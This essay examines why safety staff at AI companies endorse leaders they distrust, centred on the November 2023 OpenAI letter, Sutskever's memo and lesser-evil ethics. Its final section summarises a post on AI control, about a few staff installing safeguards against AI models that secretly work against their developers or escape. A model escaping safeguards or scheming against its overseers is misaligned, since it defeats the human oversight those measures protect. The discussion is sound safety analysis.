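# Why safety staff at AI companies back leaders they distrust

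## The choice safety staff face and the argument from the lesser evil

In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter calling for the return of Sam Altman as chief executive. In a memo to the board that year, Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later testified that he signed the letter to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

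His case is an extreme version of a more ordinary predicament. Some people who work on safety at AI companies endorse leaders they distrust, or stay in jobs they have doubts about, because they expect the alternative to be worse. They often fear talent flight, the movement of many skilled staff at about the same time, to a competitor they expect to take greater risks. Their reasoning is a version of the argument from the lesser evil, which holds that one should support something one thinks bad because refusing would bring about something worse. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on ethics and partly on facts about where staff would go and who makes which decisions.

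### What safety staff can and cannot decide

Safety staff are AI company employees whose work or main concern is preventing serious harm from the company's systems. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others study how to make a model do what its developers intend, or look for misuse after release. Sutskever belongs in this group more because of his concerns than his job title. In court he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

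Safety staff's formal power is mostly advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. It may recommend release, more testing, or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. A member of the advisory group who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore record that view, but the executives can overrule it.

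The board committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that the committee can halt a release and that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. Kolter also described many other occasions when it asked for more information before its final review. But the committee's members are directors, so staff influence them mainly through what staff choose to report and how honestly executives pass it on.

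Anthropic, the rival founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, has a different arrangement. Its decision to go ahead with a model sometimes rests partly on "marginal" risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what other developers already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve such a decision. Appealing to marginal risk is a lesser-evil argument made by a company instead of a person. The company reasons that the danger will exist anyway, so what matters is how much its model adds.

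Managers also decide who works on safety and in which team. In July 2026 OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its work to senior staff elsewhere in the company. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now has a complete view of those risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

Researchers' one informal power against all this is that they can leave. Few people know how to build and test the largest models, and competitors are eager to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned with a new board, and Fortune (2024) reported that only one of the four directors behind his dismissal remained on it.

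That episode is limited evidence of what safety staff could achieve. The threat came from the workforce as a whole, and it was credible because a rich company was ready to hire everyone at once. Five safety researchers who threatened to resign over a single release would have much less leverage, unless their skills were very hard to replace or their departure would embarrass the company. Being able to leave also doesn't necessarily give staff control over company decisions. The threat to leave in 2023 settled who would run OpenAI, but it gave nobody on the safety teams a veto over the next model.

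### Exit, voice and the range of options

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of what customers and members do when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, quietly or in public. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or in public. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation they could leave and makes them more likely to speak up while they remain. Voice is more effective when people can believably threaten to leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

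Hirschman generally assumed that exit involved no loss unless loyalty got in the way, and that voice took time and effort. But a safety researcher who leaves may lose promised shares, close colleagues and access to unreleased models, none of which a customer loses by switching brands.

The options below run from the fullest support for a leader to the fullest withdrawal of it.

| Option | In Hirschman's terms | What the company keeps |
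|---|---|---|
| Endorse the leader | Neither exit nor protest | The person's work and good name |
| Stay and say nothing | Remaining without voice | The work, and an appearance of consent |
| Stay and object inside | Voice | The work, with some friction |
| Stay and object in public | Voice | The work, at some cost to its reputation |
| Report to a regulator or the board | Voice, directed at someone with authority | The work, unless the relationship breaks down |
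| Leave quietly | Exit | The person's silence |
| Leave in public | Exit joined with voice | Neither work nor silence |
| Join or found a rival | Exit | Nothing, and a competitor gains the skill |

Reporting a chief executive to the board can be far riskier than leaving quietly. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he sent his memo only to the independent directors because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

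People also combine the options or move between them. Sutskever reported Altman to the board, then endorsed him, then left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, joined a rival, Anthropic, and later criticised Altman publicly in a court filing. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" in the filing and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Departing staff who signed one promised never to criticise the company, so they were not free to speak out when they left.

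Hirschman described how dissatisfied people make their dissatisfaction felt, by complaining or leaving. Publicly supporting the leader they are dissatisfied with fits neither well, so explaining why people do it takes a further argument.

### The argument and its premises

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who opposed the argument from the lesser evil, gave a classic account of it. Her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* concerned German officials who had kept their posts under Hitler and later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. They held that a person facing two evils has a duty to choose the lesser, and that refusing to choose is irresponsible. The legal philosopher David Luban returned to the same material in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), a study of two lawyers who served in the Third Reich. Luban insists that comparing them with present-day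 officials does not imply moral equivalence, only that the dilemma has the same structure. That caution applies even more strongly to employees of a technology company.

Applied to safety staff, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The leader or company is dangerous.
2. If I refuse my support, people or power will pass to someone more dangerous.
3. My act changes the chance of that happening.
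4. The act has no cost that outweighs the gain.

Therefore I should support the leader or company.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *q* be the probability that people or power pass to the more dangerous party if the person refuses, and *s* the same probability if the person gives support. Let *D* be the extra harm to expect from the more dangerous party compared with the present leader, and *C* the cost of the supporting act. The argument recommends support when

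(*q* − *s*) × *D* > *C*.

The more dangerous the present leader is, the weaker the argument for backing that leader, because the gap *D* between the leader and the feared alternative shrinks and the downside *C* of helping the leader stay in power grows. Someone who has filled a long memo with evidence of the leader's dishonesty therefore needs to believe the alternative is bad enough to justify backing the leader anyway. The evidence for this first premise is the leader's record, specifically what colleagues and directors saw and how much of it they knew at first hand.

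The second premise contains two claims, that people or power would really move and that they would end up in worse hands. People who agree about the leader can still disagree about this premise. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also blamed him for a pattern of dishonesty. When OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that this would betray its mission, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that his own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". The two disagreed about whether the end of OpenAI would be a greater evil than Altman's return.

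Luban finds a similar weak point in the defence of Bernhard Lösener, an Interior Ministry lawyer who helped draft the Nuremberg Laws and claimed to have narrowed their reach. Lösener said a party zealot would have replaced him if he had resigned. Luban asks why he was so sure, given that the superior who would have picked his successor was to some degree on his side. For AI companies, the corresponding evidence is where researchers have gone after leaving, whether their projects went with them, and whether their new employers took greater risks.

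The third premise is about the counterfactual, or what would have happened had this one person acted otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that a mass move of staff to a rival would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that one signature among hundreds lowers the chance of the move by one in a thousand. The signature then reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in a hundred thousand. Even a reduction that small may matter when the outcome is a catastrophe, and the costs shrink in the same way. If the letter as a whole frees a leader from oversight, each signatory is responsible for only a small part of that. The small effect of one signature therefore does not by itself refute the argument. Both the gain and the cost are larger if the signatory is famous and others follow. For someone deciding whether to stay, the premise depends on how often safety staff change what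 a company does, and on what resigning would achieve instead.

Most of the moral objections are to the fourth premise. Arendt thought that choosing the lesser evil typically corrupts judgement: "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also pointed to repetition. Each in a series of small steps can pass the test, because refusing looks likely to make things worse each time, and the series can end somewhere nobody would have accepted at the start. The inequality above doesn't prevent this, since it compares only the next two outcomes. A person can guard against it by setting a red line, an event named in advance at which to object, report or leave.

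Bernard Williams raised a different objection in 1973 with the case of George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and receives an offer to work on them. If he declines, a keener rival will take the job and push the research in more dangerous directions. Williams denied that George would be responsible for the rival's work in the way he would be for his own. On that view, a safety researcher who refuses to help is not automatically to blame for what a less careful company does next. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reply that this distinction doesn't help the people harmed.

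Estimates of the downsides are also easy to skew. A person with valuable shares and close friends at the company has a motive to believe the fourth premise, and perhaps the other three, so money and colleagues could influence how they judge the whole argument.

### Why endorsing, staying and signing need separate answers

Safety staff who stay at a company give it their labour, and those who endorse a leader, by a signature or a statement, lend their names. Those who sign a collective letter also endorse the leader, but they add a demand that somebody act and sometimes a threat if that person does not. The four premises can hold for one of these acts and fail for another.

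Staying is the choice most likely to be justified as a lesser evil, because its benefits can accumulate. A researcher who finds a flaw before release has reduced the risk, whatever they think of the chief executive, and can reconsider staying every month. Luban concludes from the cases of two lawyers that Arendt's rejection of the lesser-evil argument was too simple, and that staying can be right. The person must keep trying to do some good or prevent some concrete harm, keep a clear judgement, and have allies or at least silent sympathisers, without whom there is no room to resist. Otherwise, he advises leaving.

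A respectable person's presence can look like approval and weaken other people's doubts. Luban calls this "complicity by consorting", a phrase he borrows from the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. An AI company that employs well-known safety researchers may seem more careful than it is, even if none of them praises it. Lepora and Goodin grade complicity by four things: how bad the main wrong is, how knowingly and freely the person took part, how much the person contributed, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's aims. A worried researcher who stays in order to reduce risk scores low on shared aims. The researcher's contribution depends on the job, and someone who makes a model more capable while making it safer both increases and reduces risk. Luban argued in Lösener's case that both kinds of contribution are real and that they do not cancel out.

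A statement of trust in a leader is harder to defend on these grounds because, unlike safety work, it does not test models or prevent flaws. It has an effect because other people believe it, so if the speaker does not trust the leader, it misleads them, possibly including the directors and regulators who are supposed to hold the leader to account. A researcher could have excellent reasons to stay at a company without having any reason to vouch for its leader.

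A letter in a crisis can avoid part of that problem if it contains only a request for a decision and no claim about anybody's character. It also takes effect within days, whereas the benefits of staying may take years. But signatories cannot undo that effect, because withdrawing their names after a leader has returned with a friendlier board does not restore the old board. The case for signing therefore depends almost entirely on a forecast, made under pressure, of what would happen in the following week. Signing also does not settle whether to stay, since somebody can consistently sign to keep a company from collapsing and resign six months later.

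## The letter that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's staff letter of 20 November 2023 is the best-documented case of people at an AI company backing a leader whom some of them distrusted. Much of the evidence is sworn testimony by the main figures in the crisis, given in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's turn to profit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. His lawyers wanted testimony that would damage Altman, and the witnesses were recalling a chaotic weekend at least two years later, but their testimony includes their reasons, which signatures alone don't show.

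### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and found his board there, as De Vynck, Tiku and Verma reported in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (2023). Sutskever told him he was being dismissed, according to Fortune (2023). The vote was 4–0, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. The four were Sutskever and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and decided to leave with Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

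The directors said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports. Toner later testified that their main worries were Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, rather than the safety of ChatGPT, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Safety staff deciding whom to support that weekend therefore knew that the board had accused Altman of dishonesty, but it had not announced any danger.

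Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to resign, and the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Within two days of the dismissal, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

Staff published their letter on Monday, and by that night 747 of about 770 employees had signed it. Sutskever announced that Monday morning that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He was still on the board, so he was also calling for his own resignation.

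Five days after the dismissal, the board voted to bring Altman back, with Sutskever in favour. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. The new chair, Bret Taylor, wrote on 30 November that the board would focus on stabilising the company and improving its governance, and that he intended to step away once that was done (Taylor, 2023). He was still chair in May 2026, when he testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

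Investors led by Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return and a new board, Fortune reported that week. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied in court that he had demanded the reinstatement and described his company's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, WIRED reported, though he called these suggestions. Because the letter had Microsoft's money behind it, nobody can say how the board would have responded to the letter or to Microsoft's pressure alone.

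### What the letter demanded and threatened

The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", accused them of negotiating in bad faith, and complained that they had never produced written evidence for their allegations. They wrote that executives had proposed that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board, as the path that would best serve the mission, the company and the public. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces the letter, including the signatories' central grievance that the directors had told executives OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

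The signatories also warned that they "may" resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman were to run. They said they would do so soon unless the whole board resigned and the two men returned. An employee could sign the letter without vouching for Altman's honesty, because its accusations concerned the directors. Signing was still, in effect, an endorsement of Altman, since it meant asking for him to be put back in charge.

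Toner made the remark about the mission in response to the executives' warning about what would happen without Altman. In his October 2025 testimony, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalled that she had put it even more directly than his paraphrase. He rejected her view at the time, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

There is a good legal case for Toner's position. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, said nonprofits have no owners and their directors owe loyalty to the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. A board may dismiss a chief executive if it concludes that he or she is not advancing the mission. A nonprofit board that would never risk the company for the mission is in practice putting the company's survival first.

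The executives could reply that the mission needed an organisation to carry it out. If OpenAI collapsed, its researchers would build powerful AI somewhere else, where the nonprofit board would have no say over them. Microsoft's offer made this reply much stronger, because Altman and most of the staff could carry on together at Microsoft even if OpenAI collapsed. Even if Toner's principle was correct, following it that week could have given a poor result, since closing OpenAI would have reduced the danger only if its staff had scattered, slowed down or gone to a more careful employer.

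For a safety researcher who feared the move to Microsoft, signing was an odd sort of protection, because the letter threatened exactly that move. Suppose *b* is the chance that the board gives in, and *m* the chance of a mass move to Microsoft if it does not. The overall chance of the move is then

(1 − *b*) × *m*.

A joint letter puts pressure on the board to give in. It also makes staff more likely to leave together if the board refuses, because it helps hundreds of people coordinate their departure and makes it embarrassing to stay. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a letter the board has a 40% chance of giving in, and staff have a 50% chance of leaving together if it refuses. The chance of a mass departure is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Now suppose a letter raises the chance that staff leave after a refusal to 90%. If it also makes the board 80% likely to give in, the chance of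 a mass departure falls to 18%. If it makes the board only 50% likely to give in, that chance rises to 45%. With these figures, the letter makes a mass departure less likely only if it makes the board more than about 67% likely to give in.

The board gave in, so nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left. Its decision alone doesn't show that signing was worth the risk.

### Sutskever's memo

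Sutskever was the most prominent signatory with safety concerns. He was chief scientist, a director, and a co-leader of the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. For at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but it did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Several directors left in 2023, which ended that majority.

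After he discussed his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with the 52-page memo, which he sent by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. On its first page he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". He told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

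Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through the document, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little of it:

- He had written that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him so, passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
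- He had written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That also came from Murati, and it did not occur to him to ask Brockman.
- He had accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's internal safety board. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the review had taken place.

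"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He admitted that he had thought he knew what happened with the safety review when he had only second-hand knowledge of it. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand information can be a useful reason to investigate further. His memo had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he never discussed this with the directors and did not know whether they had followed up.

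These admissions weaken the memo as evidence but do not discredit it entirely. Sutskever had witnessed some of the conduct himself. He testified that Altman told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In 2026, Murati testified about the safety review, saying that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth, Harrison Dupré reported. The most serious of the memo's second-hand claims is therefore now supported by sworn testimony from the person who heard the statement. It still rests on her word, and Altman disputes the portrayal of him as dishonest.

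Sutskever also criticized how the board had acted. He said in 2025 that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. At the trial he added that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED. Although he had thought about the dismissal for a year, he and the other directors had not prepared for what would follow. He had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way", but within three days nearly all of them had threatened to leave.

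### His reversal

Sutskever said he changed sides to save OpenAI, not because he had changed his mind about Altman. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he told the court, as Hemmadi reported in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026). He called the reversal a "Hail Mary", meaning a last, desperate attempt. Reuters reported that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. He may therefore have learned the scale of the threat late.

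Sutskever's stated motive is plausible. It fits what he did, and it did not obviously make him look better in a case where he was also defending his vote to dismiss Altman. He denied having worried about his shares in OpenAI, a stake since worth billions. But he did not testify that he feared OpenAI's researchers would do more dangerous work elsewhere if the company were "destroyed", a step that matters for the lesser-evil argument. He described something closer to a founder's attachment. WIRED reported that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI and "simply cared for it".

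Sutskever's reaction to the proposed merger with Anthropic supports the same conclusion. The other directors were "a lot more supportive" of it than he was, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. On the Saturday or Sunday, Toner had told the other directors that Anthropic might merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had made the first approach. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were enthusiastic but raised practical difficulties. The talks ended quickly.

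Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. Asked why, he said only, "I just didn't want to." Someone whose sole aim was to keep powerful AI out of careless hands would have had to take the merger seriously, since it offered a way to replace Altman without sending everybody to Microsoft. Sutskever may have had good reasons for rejecting it, such as doubting that staff would accept it or distrusting the people proposing it. A month earlier, Toner had published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. But he gave none of these as his reason. His choice is clear evidence that a person can distrust a leader and still help to restore him, but weaker evidence that he did so because he feared a less careful competitor.

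A remark Sutskever made in 2025 is closer to a general lesser-evil argument. He said that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at handling power, and that it is very hard for anyone "who would be described as a saint" to get there. He thought choosing such a person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If every realistic candidate is flawed in this way, a leader's flaws are not enough to justify removing them, because the replacement will be flawed too. Sutskever described this as his view in 2025 and did not say that it had guided him in 2023.

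His signature probably also led many employees to conclude that the accusations against Altman had proved unfounded, which he may not have intended. They had not seen his memo, which by his own account he had shown to nobody at OpenAI except the directors and possibly Murati. They saw that a director who had voted to dismiss Altman now regretted it and wanted him back. Sutskever has never said that the accusations were unfounded, and in 2026 he was still criticising Altman's conduct in court. The letter he signed also complained that the board had given no written evidence, although he had written 52 pages of evidence for the directors himself. Asking for Altman's return while saying openly that his concerns remained would have been less misleading, but it might also have weakened the effort to hold the company together.

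### What a safety-minded signatory had reason to fear

Whether signing made sense for someone worried about safety depends on what else could have happened that week. There were three main alternatives to Altman's return.

Of the alternatives to Altman's return, a staff move to Microsoft has the strongest case for being worse. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, as it had just shown. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, Piedmont Exedra reported. Under the agreements then in force, Microsoft also had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence. That limit would have meant little if the same researchers had reached it as Microsoft employees. At the trial, Musk's lawyer raised complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through the required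 safety review, which, if accurate, would be a more specific reason for concern.

OpenAI and the proposed Microsoft subsidiary differed less than they seemed to. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, had the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, and took part in major decisions about commercial use. Altman would have led the subsidiary too, so anyone who distrusted him was comparing the same leader under two kinds of oversight. The letter also called for the removal of the directors who had just exercised the nonprofit's oversight. A signatory who wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control had to hope that its legal powers would survive and that a new board would use them.

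In principle, OpenAI under Shear was the most attractive result for a safety-minded employee who distrusted Altman. The nonprofit would have stayed in control, and Shear had publicly argued for slowing AI development. But he could run the company only if people were willing to work for him. The situation resembled a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and even a sound bank fails. By Monday, a researcher who would have been happy to stay under Shear could reasonably have believed that most colleagues would leave regardless, and each new signature on the letter made that more likely.

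So it matters when a person signed. The first signatories helped make Shear's OpenAI unworkable. By the time the seven-hundredth person signed, the choice was close to one between Altman at OpenAI and Altman at Microsoft, and a single name made very little difference to it. Sutskever's signature mattered more because he joined the call for the board's resignation early on Monday, he had a vote on the board, and his change of sides was news around the world.

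A safety researcher might well have preferred Anthropic's management to Altman's. But the talks about a merger with Anthropic were private and brief, and ordinary employees could not choose a merger by refusing to sign the letter. A workforce in revolt over the loss of Altman would probably also have rejected leaders from a competitor. The possibility of a merger is a stronger objection to the directors, if they claimed to have had no better option, than to the staff who signed.

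Nadella wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from founding a new company or going to Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. Altman would have chosen how a new company was governed. For someone whose main concern was Altman's honesty, that could have been worse than Microsoft, where he would at least have had a superior.

If a mass departure was already likely, a safety-minded employee therefore had reason to fear the break-up of OpenAI, even without believing that the directors were wrong about Altman. The same argument gave the employee no reason to fear Shear or Anthropic.

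### What is known about other signatories' motives

Rosie Campbell has given the clearest first-hand account from a member of the safety staff. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, on a team that studied how to prepare the world for superhuman AI. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she told the jury she had signed the letter only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. She believed at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

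Unlike Sutskever, Campbell named a less careful competitor and gave the danger it posed as her reason. Her words also suggest that her threat to leave was partly a bluff, since leaving would have brought about what she feared. Other signatories may have been willing to go. Campbell testified after leaving the company in disappointment, so she might have remembered her support as more reluctant than it was. In the reported parts of her testimony, she also did not say that she had distrusted Altman in November 2023. She may only have thought that OpenAI could in principle replace him but needed him that week.

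Murati's testimony is the best evidence, besides Sutskever's, that the same person could both distrust Altman and support him. She was not safety staff, but as chief technology officer she oversaw much of the work that concerned them. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

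Murati had supplied the screenshots for Sutskever's memo, but after Altman's dismissal she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. According to *Musk v altman closing arguments analysis* (2026), she also gave Altman details of what the board was doing that weekend and refused to tell employees about her part in his removal. Staff who looked to her for guidance saw the interim chief executive siding with Altman and did not know that she was a main source of the case against him. If they had known, some might have given the directors more time, and the forecast that everyone would leave might have looked less certain.

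Very little direct evidence has emerged of anyone forcing staff to sign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup," Piedmont Exedra reported. That account is secondhand and describes lobbying rather than a threat. Employees also faced milder pressures that nobody needed to organise. The count of signatures was public and rose within hours to almost the whole company, and a manager could easily have noticed a missing name. Employees were also waiting for a planned sale of their shares. These pressures probably affected some of them, but nobody can tell which ones from the list of signatures.

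The number of signatures is also a poor guide to opinion because some of Altman's critics may have signed. On the day after the dismissal, De Vynck and colleagues reported that some employees saw his drive to make OpenAI the leading AI business as a betrayal of its mission. Two days later, about 97% of the workforce had signed, so either there were very few critics or many of them signed. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have been angry at how the board had behaved or reasoned as Campbell did. It is just as hard to tell what the two dozen or so who had not signed thought, since they may have refused, been ill or missed the message.

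Campbell had signed the letter to keep OpenAI together and stop its staff from moving to Microsoft, and she got that result. She then became concerned that the directors who had replaced Toner and McCauley did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

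## The case for backing leaders or staying

Campbell's reason for signing the OpenAI letter is the first of four arguments for backing an AI company's leaders or continuing to work for them:

- Keeping a team together denies it to a less careful competitor.
- If a careful person leaves, someone who cares less will take the job.
- A few careful employees can put cheap safety measures in place when they matter most.
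- A careful company with some of the most advanced models gains influence over regulation and over how other companies behave.

These arguments are easy to run together, but they depend on different facts and can send the same researcher to different employers.

### Keeping a team together

A research team can be worth more than its members separately. People who have trained large models together know which approaches failed and whom to ask when something breaks, and a competitor that hired the whole team would gain that knowledge. Skilled staff are also scarce. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as signs that a shortage of talent is holding them back, and adds that they compete for a limited supply. If so, researchers who stay where they are cannot speed up a rival.

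This argument suits a crisis in which hundreds of people may move at once. It is weak when one researcher resigns in an ordinary month, because the rest of the team stays.

Staff are also in an awkward position when the leader who wants their support is the person who might move the team. 80,000 Hours treats Altman's apparent willingness to take OpenAI's staff to Microsoft as a reason to doubt that the company's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first. Campbell treated the same possible move as a reason to want Altman back. Both can be right, because Campbell was choosing between the outcomes available that week, while 80,000 Hours was judging whether to trust the company afterwards. But if staff give way whenever a leader might take the team somewhere worse, the leader gains from keeping that possibility open. Staff who sign for Campbell's reason therefore also have reason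 to push, after the crisis, for oversight that a leader cannot escape by changing employers.

### Who would take the job instead

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, includes a simple version of the argument about replacements. The author would much rather these companies hire people who care about AI going well than "status-climbing individuals who care less about the mission".

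The value of staying depends on how much better the researcher is than the likely replacement. Suppose a researcher would catch three in ten serious flaws in a new model, and the next person in the job would catch two. By staying, the researcher prevents one flaw in ten from being missed, not three. The difference may be small because, according to the same essay, far more people want to join these safety teams than the companies can hire. The replacement may therefore be nearly as skilled and just as worried. The argument for staying is stronger at a company that few careful people want to join, or in a job that takes years to learn.

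People also use replaceability to excuse harmful work, arguing that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing. A company's job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and where talent is scarce, an extra employee adds to the total work done. There is also a common-sense moral objection to doing harm oneself, even if it would happen regardless.

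If talent is scarce, safety researchers have a reason to stay, because leaving would reduce the amount of safety work. But scarcity also gives engineers whose main job is to make models more powerful a reason to leave, because their leaving would slow that work. Someone cannot consistently claim to be hard to replace when counting the good they do in a job and easy to replace when counting the harm.

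### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) is about what a few safety staff could do at a company that does not share their concerns. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, meaning ways to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if the systems try to.

Shlegeris writes that a very careful developer would make a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough to use. He usually takes "safe enough" to mean less than a 1% chance that the company's AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safeguards. He doubts that competition will allow that much caution. Even a reasonable company in a great hurry would take much larger risks, and an unreasonable one would make little effort and carry out its safety measures badly.

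In Shlegeris's scenario, the ten people work at an unreasonable company. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but do not take seriously the danger that a model might secretly work against them. The ten take this danger seriously but have little political capital. Shlegeris writes that all they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. They have some freedom because employees there, as at many start-ups, can get on with projects.

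Safety staff could gather concrete evidence of danger to win over colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape or cause other serious harm, or try to build a model whose judgement they would be as comfortable as possible relying on. Whatever they choose has to use few resources and create almost no work for others. They can run a complicated safeguard themselves, but one that other teams have to use must be very simple, or the company will remove it.

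Their priorities also depend on the company's position. If it is one of several careless companies at about the same level, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research for the public good to people elsewhere. If it is clearly ahead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. He thinks having ten people inside is much better than having none, but in both cases he expects many more worried people outside the company, and he wants them to develop methods now that the ten could use on a small budget.

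#### What the commenters disputed

Commenters disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total. A simple estimate is 1%, since the company would have about 1,000 researchers. The commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought the ten could get more than their share by proposing things that were plainly reasonable on several grounds, such as monitoring how employees used the company's models. Another commenter, drawing on experience at Google, suggested about 0.3%, because the ten would not be doing the research that needs the most computing power and their work would presumably be less useful to the company than what its other researchers had chosen to do.

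A third commenter thought that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If spread evenly, that is 5% of the original amount each year, which is less than 3% of the new total once a company's computing power has grown by more than two thirds. Senior members of the team left in 2024 after reportedly not getting the promised resources, according to 80,000 Hours. If OpenAI did not keep a public promise, a careless company seems unlikely to give 3% to ten people it merely tolerates.

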